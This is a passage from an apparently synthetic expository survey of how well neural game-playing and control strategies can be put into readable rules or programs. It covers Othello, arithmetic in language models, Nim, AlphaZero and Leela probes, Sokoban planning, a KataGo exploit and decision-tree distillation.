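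The network predicts legal moves very well. A small replica for a six-by-six board, with six million parameters, predicted legal moves 99.97 per cent of the time. Researchers can also read the position off the network's activations with a simple formula, if they ask which discs belong to the player to move instead of which are black. This result was encouraging in 2023 because it suggested that the network had an orderly method for tracking the board.

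In 2024, a group examined an eight-layer version and found many independent rules, each of which computed the contents of squares in a small part of the board. The group's best guess was that the network had learned only a collection of these heuristics, but the report was interim and the group couldn't rule out that the network had also learned a short algorithm.

A collection of partial rules may be close to the best that this type of network can do. A short program for Othello would replay the game, updating the board after each of up to 60 moves. A transformer with eight layers has only eight steps, so it can't run that loop, and the rules of Othello are long when written without one.

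### How language models add

Researchers disagree about whether large language models add numbers by a single method or by many partial rules. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue for many partial rules. They traced arithmetic to a small share of the neurons, about 1.5 per cent per layer in one model, and found that many of these respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 47 + 38, one neuron might raise the probability of answers between 80 and 90, while another raises the probability of answers that end in 5. Together the neurons make 85 the most likely answer, although no single neuron does the addition. According to Nikankin and colleagues, such combinations explain most of the models' accuracy.

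The labels for individual neurons can be rough. For example, one neuron is labelled as favouring results around 5. The three numbers it promotes most are 5, 005 and 05, which fit the label, but the next three are 948, 891 and 349, which don't.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three mid-sized models use a version of the Clock. In their account, a model represents a number by its size and its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. This takes nine quantities, one for size and two for each circle. When they replaced a model's own representation of a number with one built from these quantities, the replacement affected the model's answers in much the same way as the original. They couldn't identify the exact trigonometric operations that combine the two numbers being added, so their account is less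 complete than the one for the small network.

The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A number's position on a circle that repeats every ten depends only on its last digit, so a neuron that reads this position could appear to follow a rule about answers ending in 5, and one that reads the number's size could appear to follow a rule about a range. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, some components approximated the sum while others worked out its last digit. It is still unclear whether the partial rules are parts of one general method or a collection of separate rules that happens to cover the sums seen in training.

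### Nim and the difficulty of parity

Bouton's rule for Nim is to leave a binary sum of zero, and it is as short as the rule for modular addition. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) tested whether networks could learn this rule by self-play, as AlphaZero learned chess. The journal *Machine Learning* has since published the study, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (March 2026).

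The smallest game began with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 objects. The six-heap game added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap game also added one of 13. Like Leela Chess Zero's network, each network produced move probabilities (the policy) and an estimate of who would win (the value) to guide a search, here with 50 to 100 simulations per move. Because Bouton's rule gives the right answer in every position, Zhou and Riis could check both outputs directly.

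| Heaps | Positions | Accuracy of the value | Policy's preferred move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | much better than a random choice |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% | smaller advantage |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | about as good as a random choice |

The five-heap game has fewer positions than noughts and crosses. Exactly a tenth of the five-heap positions are lost for the player to move, so always predicting a win would match the 90 per cent accuracy. The policy results and individual positions are better evidence of what the networks learned.

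With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven from the largest heap. The policy gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight, which loses. The search didn't correct this: in over four million simulations, it tried the winning move about nine times. In the seven-heap starting position, the policy hardly distinguished between moves at all, and a search of the same length found none of the winning ones. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of 9 as one of these, but the winning move there is to take three.)

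The networks still got better at beating earlier versions of themselves, although with seven heaps they stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis use "champion" for a player with the equivalent of a weak solution and "expert" for one with the equivalent of a strong solution. In a game that starts with one heap of two and 100 heaps of one, a network can become a champion by memorising a few moves, but to become an expert it has to tell whether the number of remaining heaps is odd or even.

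They blame the failure on parity, a kind of problem in which changing any one bit reverses the answer, so seeing most of a position gives no hint about who is winning. In chess, by contrast, a player who can see only half the board but has an extra queen there is probably ahead. Self-play makes the problem worse because the wrong player often wins a weak network's games, and those results become its training data. The poor network then misdirects the search that is supposed to improve it.

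Two control experiments support part of this explanation. When Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables, the table for choosing moves became about twice as accurate as the policy network, so self-play could produce better moves. In the second experiment, each player owned certain heaps and could take only from those, and the network mastered this version within ten rounds. That comparison is weaker than it seems because the best strategy in the new game is always to take one object, which is far easier to learn than almost any other rule.

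Networks can represent parity, although Zhou and Riis describe the obstacle as one of representation. In one of Michaud and colleagues' tasks, a recurrent network had to report, after each bit in a list, whether the number of 1s so far was odd. It learned this perfectly, and MIPS turned it into a program. That network received the correct answer after every bit, so it only had to learn to switch its answer whenever it read a 1. The Nim networks received only one verdict for each whole position, and that verdict was often wrong. Modular addition is like parity in that seeing only one of the inputs gives no hint about the answer, but it combines just two numbers and its training answers are always correct.

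Riis's follow-up web page, *NIM*, gives similar evidence. It compares a network that sees only the current position with one that also sees the previous position. The first stays near chance, while the second can learn a local rule for returning the binary sum to zero after the opponent's move. If the sum was zero before that move, the new sum depends only on the old and new sizes of one heap, so the network no longer has to take all the heaps into account. The rule helps a player who is already winning, but not one who has to judge an unfamiliar position from scratch.

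Zhou and Riis tested one type of recurrent network, which reads the heaps in order although the order makes no difference to the game. They don't claim to have proved that self-play can't master Nim, and they suggest trying designs that ignore the order. Strong chess networks can also make parity mistakes. In a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim, Leela Chess Zero's policy gave a probability of 50.4 per cent to a losing move and 20.7 per cent to the winning one, but a search of only a few positions corrected the mistake.

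## How much of a strong game-playing network has been put into words?

Leela Chess Zero's network and its search can rank different moves first, as they do in the chess position built to imitate Nim. Either move could count as "Leela's strategy", so anyone describing such a program has to choose between them. Most researchers have studied the network alone. They have found many familiar concepts and a few parts of its method, but nobody has yet written rules that reproduce the play of a strong chess or Go program.

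### Two strategies in one program

Like Leela, AlphaZero uses its network's move probabilities and estimates of the result to guide a search, which runs many simulations. Each one starts at the current position and follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates this position, and the program adds the result to the averages for all the moves that led there. The most promising move m is the one with the highest value of

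Q(m) + c · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m))

Q(m) is the average result of the simulations that have tried m, n(m) is the number of those simulations, P(m) is the network's initial probability for m, and N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position. The factor c determines how much P(m) counts.

Suppose that c is 1 and N is 100. The network's favourite has a probability of 0.6, and 80 simulations have given it an average of 0.10, so its total is 0.17. Another move has a probability of only 0.05, but two simulations have given it an average of 0.30, so its total is 0.47 and the search tries it next. If the results stay good, this move will overtake the favourite. At the end, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

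McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used 800 search simulations per move in the training games for *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. Training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, so the network gradually learns some of what the search finds. But the search can still override the network, and in Leela's endgame tests this removed most of the network's mistakes.

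"AlphaZero's strategy" can mean the move its network prefers before any search, the move chosen after 800 search simulations, or the move chosen after 80,000. An explanation that is accurate for one of these may be wrong for the others. The search takes only a few lines to describe, so researchers have concentrated on explaining the network.

### Reading chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero trained without human games, so it might have learned chess using concepts that no player would recognise. To find out, McGrath and colleagues looked for human concepts in its network. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, such as 1 if a player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated concepts, such as mobility and king safety, from Stockfish 8, a chess program whose evaluation function people wrote by hand. They also programmed 116 of their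 own, including forks, pins and features of the pawn structure.

A probe is a simple formula that predicts a concept from a network's activations. AlphaZero's network has 20 main layers with 16,384 activations each, written here as z₁, z₂ and so on. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

For most of the concepts, McGrath and colleagues fitted the probe's weights on 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that kept most weights at zero, and tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. They left the network unchanged. Any concept can in principle be computed from the board, but a formula this simple can predict it only if the network has already done most of the computation. As a check, they also fitted probes to the raw board and to the untrained network, and many concepts were much harder to predict from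 these.

McGrath and colleagues scored the probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always giving the average. After the network had trained for 64,000 steps, r² for Stockfish's overall score of a position exceeded 0.75 from the tenth layer on. At 0.75, the typical error is half what it would be from always giving the average. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. The researchers concluded that the network looks at least one move ahead without help from the search.

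Other concepts were hard or impossible to predict, especially those about pawns. This may be due to the probes, because a concept that depends on many pieces needs many weights, which the penalty discourages. Stockfish's scores for threats and material were easiest to predict in an early layer and harder in later ones. The network may use this information and then discard it, or it may store it in a form that the probes can't detect.

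The probes' largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score followed a pattern. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe scored White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. The disagreement was greatest halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays out the exchange, but AlphaZero's network has to account for them.

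The journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), describes the results as far from a complete understanding of the system. Nobody has measured what share of AlphaZero's moves these concepts would explain.

### Why a concept is not yet a rule

Even if probes recovered every concept perfectly, they would describe the position without naming a move. They might show that White is a pawn ahead and has slightly more mobile pieces but the less safe king. A rule would also have to state how much king safety is worth in pawns, when that changes, and which move follows.

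A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the concept. It may have picked up something that usually occurs with the concept, or information that has no effect on the network's output. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) found only a moderate correlation between how well a probe could predict a concept and how important that concept was to the game-playing programs it tested.

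The usual remedy is to change the concept and check whether the network's move changes. This is difficult in chess because concepts depend on one another. If a queen is shielding its king from an enemy rook, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can edit the network's activations instead, but McGrath and colleagues warn that this may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, and its output may then be meaningless.

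### Using patterns in Hex

A less direct test uses positions that a player can win only by using the concept. Lovering, Forde and colleagues did this for Hex in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, with an AlphaZero-type program on a 9 by 9 board. The simplest of their nine patterns is the bridge, two stones of the same colour with two empty cells between them, each touching both stones. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player takes the other and the stones are connected. This is the pairing strategy again, applied to two cells.

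Lovering and colleagues fitted probes to detect each pattern in the network, using artificial boards with and without it. For each pattern that connects stones, they also built 100 boards on which the right reply would win the game and any other would lose it. By the end of training, the program could use all of these patterns to win. During training, the search began to find the right replies before the probes could detect the patterns, so the concepts seem to have started in the search and then passed into the network.

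The program did less well with "dead" cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them. Hex players learn the useful rule "never fill a dead cell", but it doesn't describe this program, which wasted moves on dead cells in about a quarter of the tests. A wasted move doesn't matter if the game is already decided, and nothing in training penalises it.

These tests show that the program can use a pattern in a forced position, but they don't show how it chooses a move in an open one. In all the tests for connecting patterns, the opponent was about to complete a chain, so a more general habit of blocking chains might explain some of the successes. Lovering and colleagues also didn't show that failing to recognise a pattern causes the program to misplay it. No one has measured how much of the program's play in whole games the nine patterns explain.

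### Predicting what Go players say

Many Go concepts have no exact definition, so researchers can't easily write a function that computes them. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) used human comments instead. They collected 9,524 full-size games with 458,182 comments, which volunteers had written to help weaker players. They then tried to predict from a network's activations which words the comment on a position would contain.

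The experiments used one network trained to imitate human moves and another, ELF OpenGo, trained by self-play. If one position is chosen at random from those whose comments contain a given word, and another from those whose comments don't, the score below is the probability that a probe ranks the first higher. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Word | Rough meaning | Imitation network | Self-play network |
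|---|---|---|---|
| pincer | attack on a stone approaching a corner | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| ko | repeated capture | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| atari | threat to capture | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| eye | surrounded empty space | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| force | require an immediate answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| opponents | ordinary word, for comparison | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The ordinary word "opponents" was easier to predict than "atari" or "eye", two of the most basic terms in Go. Tomlin and colleagues suggest that such words tend to occur together with certain Go concepts. If so, a Go term could also score high because it occurs together with other concepts, so a high score doesn't show that the network has that particular concept.

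A low score is also inconclusive, because commentators often leave out what both players can see and discuss moves that nobody played. When Tomlin and colleagues used a program to detect cuts, eyes, ladders and walls on the board, the average scores rose from 0.68 and 0.70 for the words to 0.96 and 0.98. The two networks also found the same words easy or hard, with a correlation of 0.97, although one had learned from people and the other from self-play. The scores may therefore reflect the comments more than either network. They don't measure how many of the networks' moves the terms explain.

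### Teaching grandmasters without words

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people don't yet have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it rejected. For each concept, a program looked for a set of weights, most of them zero, that made the weighted sum of the activations higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. This set of weights, called a concept vector, represents whatever the preferred line has more of, even if nobody has named it.

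Schut and colleagues kept a vector only if it was teachable and new. They counted it as teachable if another AI program improved faster after studying positions that matched it, and as new if it contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

In one position that matched a concept, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, and this is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but write that such labels are hard to give without oversimplifying.

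They therefore taught the concepts by example. Four leading grandmasters, who had all been world champions in some form of the game, solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to others, and then solved a new set. The preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the percentages of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
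|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 | 17 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 | 6 |

These percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per round for three of the players and 16 for the fourth. If those counts are right, the four players together solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with this type of puzzle or from differences in difficulty between the sets.

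John Roycroft had a table of perfect moves for two bishops against a knight and still struggled to learn the ending. The grandmasters had the advantage of studying examples grouped by a common idea. But they did not learn a list of rules, and even after the teaching they missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the puzzles. It is not known how much of AlphaZero's play these concepts cover.

### Looking ahead without search

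Leela's chess network can look ahead to future moves before any search begins. Erik Jenner and colleagues showed this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), using a transformer version of Leela. This version has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter those for a single square.

The experiment used puzzles that this network solved but a weaker one didn't. For each puzzle, researchers made a slightly altered position in which the solution no longer worked, then copied the activations for one square from the altered position into the original. The network's probability for the correct first move often fell sharply when that square was where the player's second move would land. Most other squares had much less effect. So the network was using information about a move that the player could make only after the opponent's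 reply.

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict that later move. It was right 92 per cent of the time in positions where the network found a single best line. In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz found signs that the network uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly between positions.

This is stronger evidence than a probe alone, because interfering with the activations changed the network's choice. But it concerns selected puzzles with a clear solution. The 92 per cent measures how often the probe identified one planned move, not how much of Leela's play anyone can explain. The evidence also doesn't explain how the network selects which lines to consider, or what it does in quiet positions where no line wins by force.

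### One channel for ladders

People have a short rule for ladders in Go. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a group of stones. Each time the defender extends the group, the attacker threatens it again, and the stones form a staircase across the board. If the staircase reaches the edge, the attacker captures the group. If it first meets a suitably placed defending stone, called a ladder breaker, the group escapes. In simple cases, a player can predict the outcome by following the staircase's path by eye and looking for a ladder breaker.

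Leela Zero, a Go program from the same tradition as AlphaZero, learned through self-play to judge simple ladders. Its network has 47 million parameters in 40 blocks of 256 channels, where each channel is a grid with one number for each point of the board. On 50 pairs of artificial positions, the network typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7 per cent without a breaker and 3.4 per cent with one.

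To find where the network stores this judgement, a researcher ran it on a board without a breaker and replaced some of its activations with those from a matching board that had one. Replacing only the 1,805 numbers in channel 118 of the first five blocks produced 79.9 per cent of the difference in output between the two boards, on a logarithmic scale. That would lower a typical probability from 39.7 to about 6 per cent. No other channel had more than a fifth of the effect.

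Working out how channel 118 computes its result was much harder. The researcher identified 154 places in the first four blocks that contribute to the channel, but together they accounted for only about 40 per cent of its effect. The channel behaves almost identically when there is no ladder on the board, so some other part of the network must detect the ladder. Channel 118 handles only one of the four directions in which a ladder can run, and the others appear to have their own channels, whereas a person needs only one rule for all four.

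The 79.9 per cent is one of the few measurements of how much of a strong network's behaviour a known component controls. It applies to one decision, in one type of position and one direction. Even for that decision, it shows where the network stores its verdict, but most of the calculation behind the verdict remains unexplained. Nobody has such a figure for Leela Zero's play as a whole.

The same investigation found that the network's probability of passing (making no move) can depend on which way the board is turned. The network stores information about passing along the top edge of the board, and points in the third row from the bottom slightly affect that information. The researcher therefore predicted that the network would be more likely to pass when a position had attractive moves in that row. When one such position was tested in all four orientations, the probability of passing was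 two to three times as high in the predicted orientation as in the others. Rules about good play would treat the four orientations alike because they are equivalent in Go, but a completely faithful explanation of the network has to include the difference.

### A plan for pushing boxes

Researchers have come closest to describing a network's whole method in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a walled grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck for good. The network has about 1.29 million parameters and no separate search program. It is recurrent, so it carries its activations over from one move to the next and can keep working on a plan.

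In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues used probes to predict, from the network's activations, which direction it would next push a box from each square. The predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets, often well before the first push. When Bush and colleagues changed the activations to describe a different path, the network tended to follow the new path, so these activations guide its moves.

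In 2025, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out much of how the network computes such plans. Certain channels correspond to the directions up, down, left and right. A high number in one of these channels marks a planned push of a box from that square in that direction. At each step, the weights extend the planned paths by a square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a path runs into an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase its last few squares, so another path can form.

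This account is short enough to remember, and it explains some puzzling behaviour. In an earlier study, from 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network sometimes walks in circles before tackling a difficult level. The extra moves give it more time to calculate, and it solves more levels when it gets extra time at the start. They also modified the network to handle boards larger than the 10 by 10 grids it had trained on, and it solved some very different and difficult levels, which a network that had only memorised familiar layouts could hardly have done.

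Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless call their description partial. Nobody seems to have measured the share of levels in which the written procedure, without the network's weights, would predict the network's moves.

### Short procedures that consult long evaluations

A planning procedure can be very short even if the evaluations it relies on aren't. Minimax fits on one line, and so does AlphaZero's formula for choosing which move to explore. Both require an estimate of how good a position is. AlphaZero gets this estimate from a network with millions of weights, so replacing the formula with a written explanation would hardly shorten the description of the whole program.

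The search makes part of each decision readable. For example, it can show that a rook sacrifice forces checkmate within four moves, and a person can check this. But if the line of play ends in an unclear position that the network rates at 0.3, the search shows only how the program reached that position, not why the network rated it that way.

A program's evaluation function can contain less if the program searches further, and a search to the end of the game needs only the rules. Programmers could read Stockfish 8's evaluation function, and the program still played far better than any person because it searched enormous numbers of positions. The fading scores for material and threats in AlphaZero's later layers suggest that Stockfish's function doesn't explain AlphaZero.

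In the Sokoban network, the plan and the evaluation share the same weights. The rule for extending a path is simple because it only records how each push changes a box's position. The hard part of a level is often choosing from several open paths one that won't block another box 30 moves later. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so unless P equals PSPACE, no fast procedure can always make this choice correctly on boards of every size. A short description of how the network builds plans may therefore be accurate but not predict which plan it will settle on in a hard level.

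### A weakness in a superhuman Go program

KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, beats the best human players. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues reported that they had trained another program specifically to beat it. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the new program. Its strategy exploited KataGo's misjudgement of large groups of stones joined in a ring. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the strategy and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

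The cause is still uncertain. One conjecture is that the network counts a group's safe spaces by passing partial totals from stone to stone, and counts some spaces more than once when the stones form a ring. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three kinds of defence, including a different type of network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents still beat all of them, mostly with variations of the same plan.

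Neither the millions of games that showed KataGo's strength nor Go proverbs, which describe good play, revealed this weakness. Nobody has measured how much of KataGo's play a written account could predict. An account could match every move in a large collection of ordinary games and still be wrong about positions with such rings, because they hardly ever occur in ordinary games.

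## How much strength is lost when a learned strategy is rewritten as a tree or program?

Researchers can turn a network's strategy into rules without understanding the network. They build a decision tree or program that imitates it, let the copy play, and compare its score with the network's. A tree with three nodes can keep a pole balanced on a cart as well as a network can. Nobody has built a readable copy of a strong chess or Go network, so for those games the best evidence comes from comparing hand-written programs with learned ones.

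### Strength against length

The loss depends on how long the tree or program is allowed to be. The best achievable score never falls as the allowed length increases, because a longer program can do anything a shorter one can. For the second player in misère Connect Four, a one-sentence rule is enough to reach the maximum score. For a task without any regularities, the best score would keep rising until the program was as long as a table listing the action for every situation.

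The score from an experiment is only a lower bound on the curve. If a 100-node tree plays badly, there may be no good tree of that size, or the method may have failed to find one. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), even VIPER, a well-known method for copying networks, builds trees that are not the best for their size.

The curve also depends on what a single test may contain. Most trees compare one quantity with a fixed number, as in "is the ball more than 12 units from the left?" To tell whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, such a tree needs a long series of tests, because both positions vary. An "oblique" tree, which can test a weighted sum of quantities, can check in one test whether the ball's position minus the paddle's is less than zero.

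*MoËT* (2019) combines several small trees with a formula that decides which of them to use. On one control task, its best compromise between size and score used two trees with no tests, each giving a fixed action, whereas VIPER's best compromise was a tree of depth six. The formula alone therefore determined which action to take, so the shorter description wasn't necessarily easier to read.

### VIPER

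Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which works as follows:

1. The network plays some games, and the program records each situation together with the network's action.
2. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to these records.
3. The tree plays some games. For every situation it reaches, the network supplies the action it would have taken.
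4. The program adds these answers to the records and fits a new tree.
5. After many rounds of steps 3 and 4, it keeps the tree that scores best.

The tree has to play in step 3 because its mistakes lead to situations the network never reaches, so records of the network's own games don't show what to do there.

VIPER also gives more weight to situations in which a mistake is costly. The weight of a situation s is

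V(s) − min Q(s, a)

V(s) is the expected total reward the network will collect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected total if it first takes action a. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is the reward lost by taking the worst one. Pushing the cart either way does little harm when the pole is upright, but the wrong push loses all the remaining reward when the pole is about to fall.

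Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show that a copy that agrees with the network more often can play much worse, so agreement shouldn't be the only goal. The network walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a prize. There is a slightly smaller prize at the other end. A copy that always goes left agrees with the network at every step except the turn but wins nothing, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward.

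VIPER's trees lost little or nothing in four tasks:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Bastani and colleagues also measured how large a tree must be to reach a given score in Atari Pong. A tree of 31 nodes was enough to draw level with the opponent and one of 127 nodes to win by 20 points, but winning by the maximum of 21 took 769 nodes, about six times as many. An older method, which ignores how serious each mistake is, needed 127, 3,459 and 7,967 nodes for the same three scores. The network played from the screen image, while the trees were given the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, so they didn't have to recognise these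 objects in the image.

A tree can get a perfect score in test games and still have a fault. The tree for simplified Pong lost none of its 50 games, but a program that checks logical formulas found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't make this mistake. Bastani and colleagues located the faulty part of the tree and corrected it by adding one test at the top. The checking program then proved, in under five seconds, that the repaired tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen at a speed within certain limits.

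### Harder tasks and stronger networks

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 copies of networks in the form of ordinary trees, oblique trees, simple weighted sums and very small networks. To compare the copies fairly, they wrote each one as plain Python without loops. They then measured the program's size, which reflects how much there is to read, and the time it took to choose an action, which reflects how much a person would have to work through for one decision. Trees chose actions quickly because each decision follows only one branch. However, a small network's program could be smaller than that of a tree with a similar number of parameters.

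One of the copies drives a car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. It calculates three weighted sums of the car's position and speed, one for each action, and takes the action with the highest sum. Near the bottom of the valley, this means pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving, but a reader has to work that out from constants such as −30.830 and 22.592.

On classic control tasks like this one, the copies almost always matched the network. On simulated robots and Atari games, they fell short on average. Some fairly simple copies did reach the target score for Pong, where the input was 20 numbers, and for half-cheetah, a simulated robot with 17. None reached it for Seaquest, a submarine game with 180. However, the trees had at most a few hundred nodes, so a larger tree might have succeeded. The type of copy that offered the best compromise between score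 and simplicity depended on the task. It was a tree for Pong and a small network for landing a spacecraft.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves (endpoints that give an action) and then cut them down. Before any cutting, the average scores were:

| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
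| Lunar lander, on/off engines | 149 | 233 |
| Lunar lander, adjustable engines | 262 | 236 |
| Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walker | 3,917 | 1,815 |

In the landing task with on/off engines, the tree did better than the network it was derived from, perhaps because the network had overfitted to its training. But the half-cheetah tree scored 44 per cent lower than its network, and the walker tree 54 per cent lower.

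VIPER's half-cheetah tree lost only 4 per cent, but if the two versions of the task are comparable, Ringer and Tokic's tree performs better with about a fifth as many nodes. Their tree lost more because it was copying a network twice as strong, so the percentage lost depends as much on the network as on the tree.

Ringer and Tokic's most successful method for shortening a tree removes the branches that the strategy uses least, tests the tree again, and restores them if the score has dropped too far. For the lander with adjustable engines, the average score fell from 236 with 1,024 leaves to 164 with 126, then rose to 206 with 32. A score of 200 counts as solving the task. Individual landings varied so widely that part of this fall and rise may be chance.

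Researchers disagree about how large a readable tree can be. *SPOT* (2025) counts a tree as understandable if a person can follow its decisions by hand, which requires a limit on its size. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) limits its programs to a depth of four, although deeper ones would be stronger. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) calls its trees, which have about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20, an interpretable record of a controller's behaviour. A person could check any one decision in at most 20 steps, but could hardly learn the strategy from trees this large.

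*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that its programs are as strong as the networks they copy. Ringer and Tokic built their first trees with the same method, so their results for the running robots show that this doesn't hold for every task at that size. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that copying works badly if a tree can't approximate the network being copied well. A different strategy of equal strength might be easier to write as a tree, so experiments with copies can overstate how much strength must be lost.

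### Board games

*Machine Discovery of Comprehensible Strategies for Simple Games Using Meta-interpretive Learning* (Muggleton and Hocquette, 2019) describes MIGO, a program that learns logical rules for board games directly, without copying a network. MIGO started with only the concepts of a legal move, a won board and a drawn board. It learned noughts and crosses by playing against a perfect opponent. Such an opponent would never let MIGO recover from a mistake, so if MIGO won, every move it had made must have been correct.

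The first rule MIGO learned is to make a move that wins at once. The second is to make a move after which the opponent can neither win at once nor stop MIGO from winning on its next turn. This describes a fork without mentioning lines or corners. The third rule extends this by one more move, and similar rules cover draws. MIGO plays the quickest win it can find, and plays for a draw only if it can't find a win.

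These rules are short because they are a form of minimax. To apply the second one, a player must check all the opponent's replies. In Hexapawn, a small game with chess pawns, one round of play and learning took about 0.003 seconds on a three-by-three board and 3.9 seconds on a four-by-four board, over a thousand times as long. Muggleton and Hocquette attribute this increase to the computation needed to carry out the strategy.

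In *Towards Cognitive-Plausible Explanations for Board Game Agents with Genetic Programming*, Eberhardinger, Rupp and colleagues (2025) looked for rules that describe the board directly. They used a genetic algorithm to generate small programs that compare squares, for example by checking whether two squares hold the same mark. A decision tree then used these programs to predict the moves of a minimax player. For noughts and crosses, 21 programs were enough to account for 319 moves, and the explanations of individual moves made sense. For 439 moves in Connect Four, the tree used 379 programs, and the researchers call it incomprehensible. Most of the programs involved only one or two squares, and the researchers suggest adding more general concepts, such as counting pieces. They explained recorded moves and did not measure how well the trees would play.

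The widest comparison covers 43 board games, including chess, Go and Hex. In *Extracting tactics learned from self-play in general games*, Soemers, Samothrakis and colleagues (2023) started with strategies that were already simpler than a neural network, each adding up weights for several hundred local patterns around a possible move, such as completing a line. They then copied these strategies into trees. In most of the 13 smallest games, deeper trees played better until the gains levelled off. Trees in the form of a rule list played worse than balanced trees of the same depth, partly because a balanced tree of depth five can use 31 patterns, while a rule list of that depth can use only five.

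The shorter descriptions did better when they guided a search. In 30 larger games, guided programs played against the same kind of search without guidance, with one second per move. Programs guided by a tree of depth three won 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 58 per cent for those guided by the full set of patterns, probably because calculating hundreds of patterns left too little time for searching. But the median win rate was 69 per cent for both, so the difference in averages may reflect a few games in which the full set did very badly.

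Some of the patterns at the top of the trees were familiar. Two single-test trees for noughts and crosses in effect amounted to the rules "block a line of two" and "take the centre". One tree for Hex began by discouraging a type of move, and Soemers and colleagues could not identify a reason for it. They suspected that this preference reflected the weak play the program had learned from.

### Stockfish's two evaluation functions

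Stockfish offers a rare comparison between readable and learned evaluation of positions using the same search. Until 2020, it relied on a hand-written evaluation function, with constants tuned in huge numbers of test games. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network, with about ten million weights, trained to predict the scores that Stockfish gave to positions after a moderately deep search.

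In a test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest against the version with the hand-written function. This is a score of 63 per cent, or a lead of about 93 points on the Elo rating scale. With more computing power per move, the lead was 89 points. The network took longer to evaluate each position, so its version examined fewer positions in the same time but still won.

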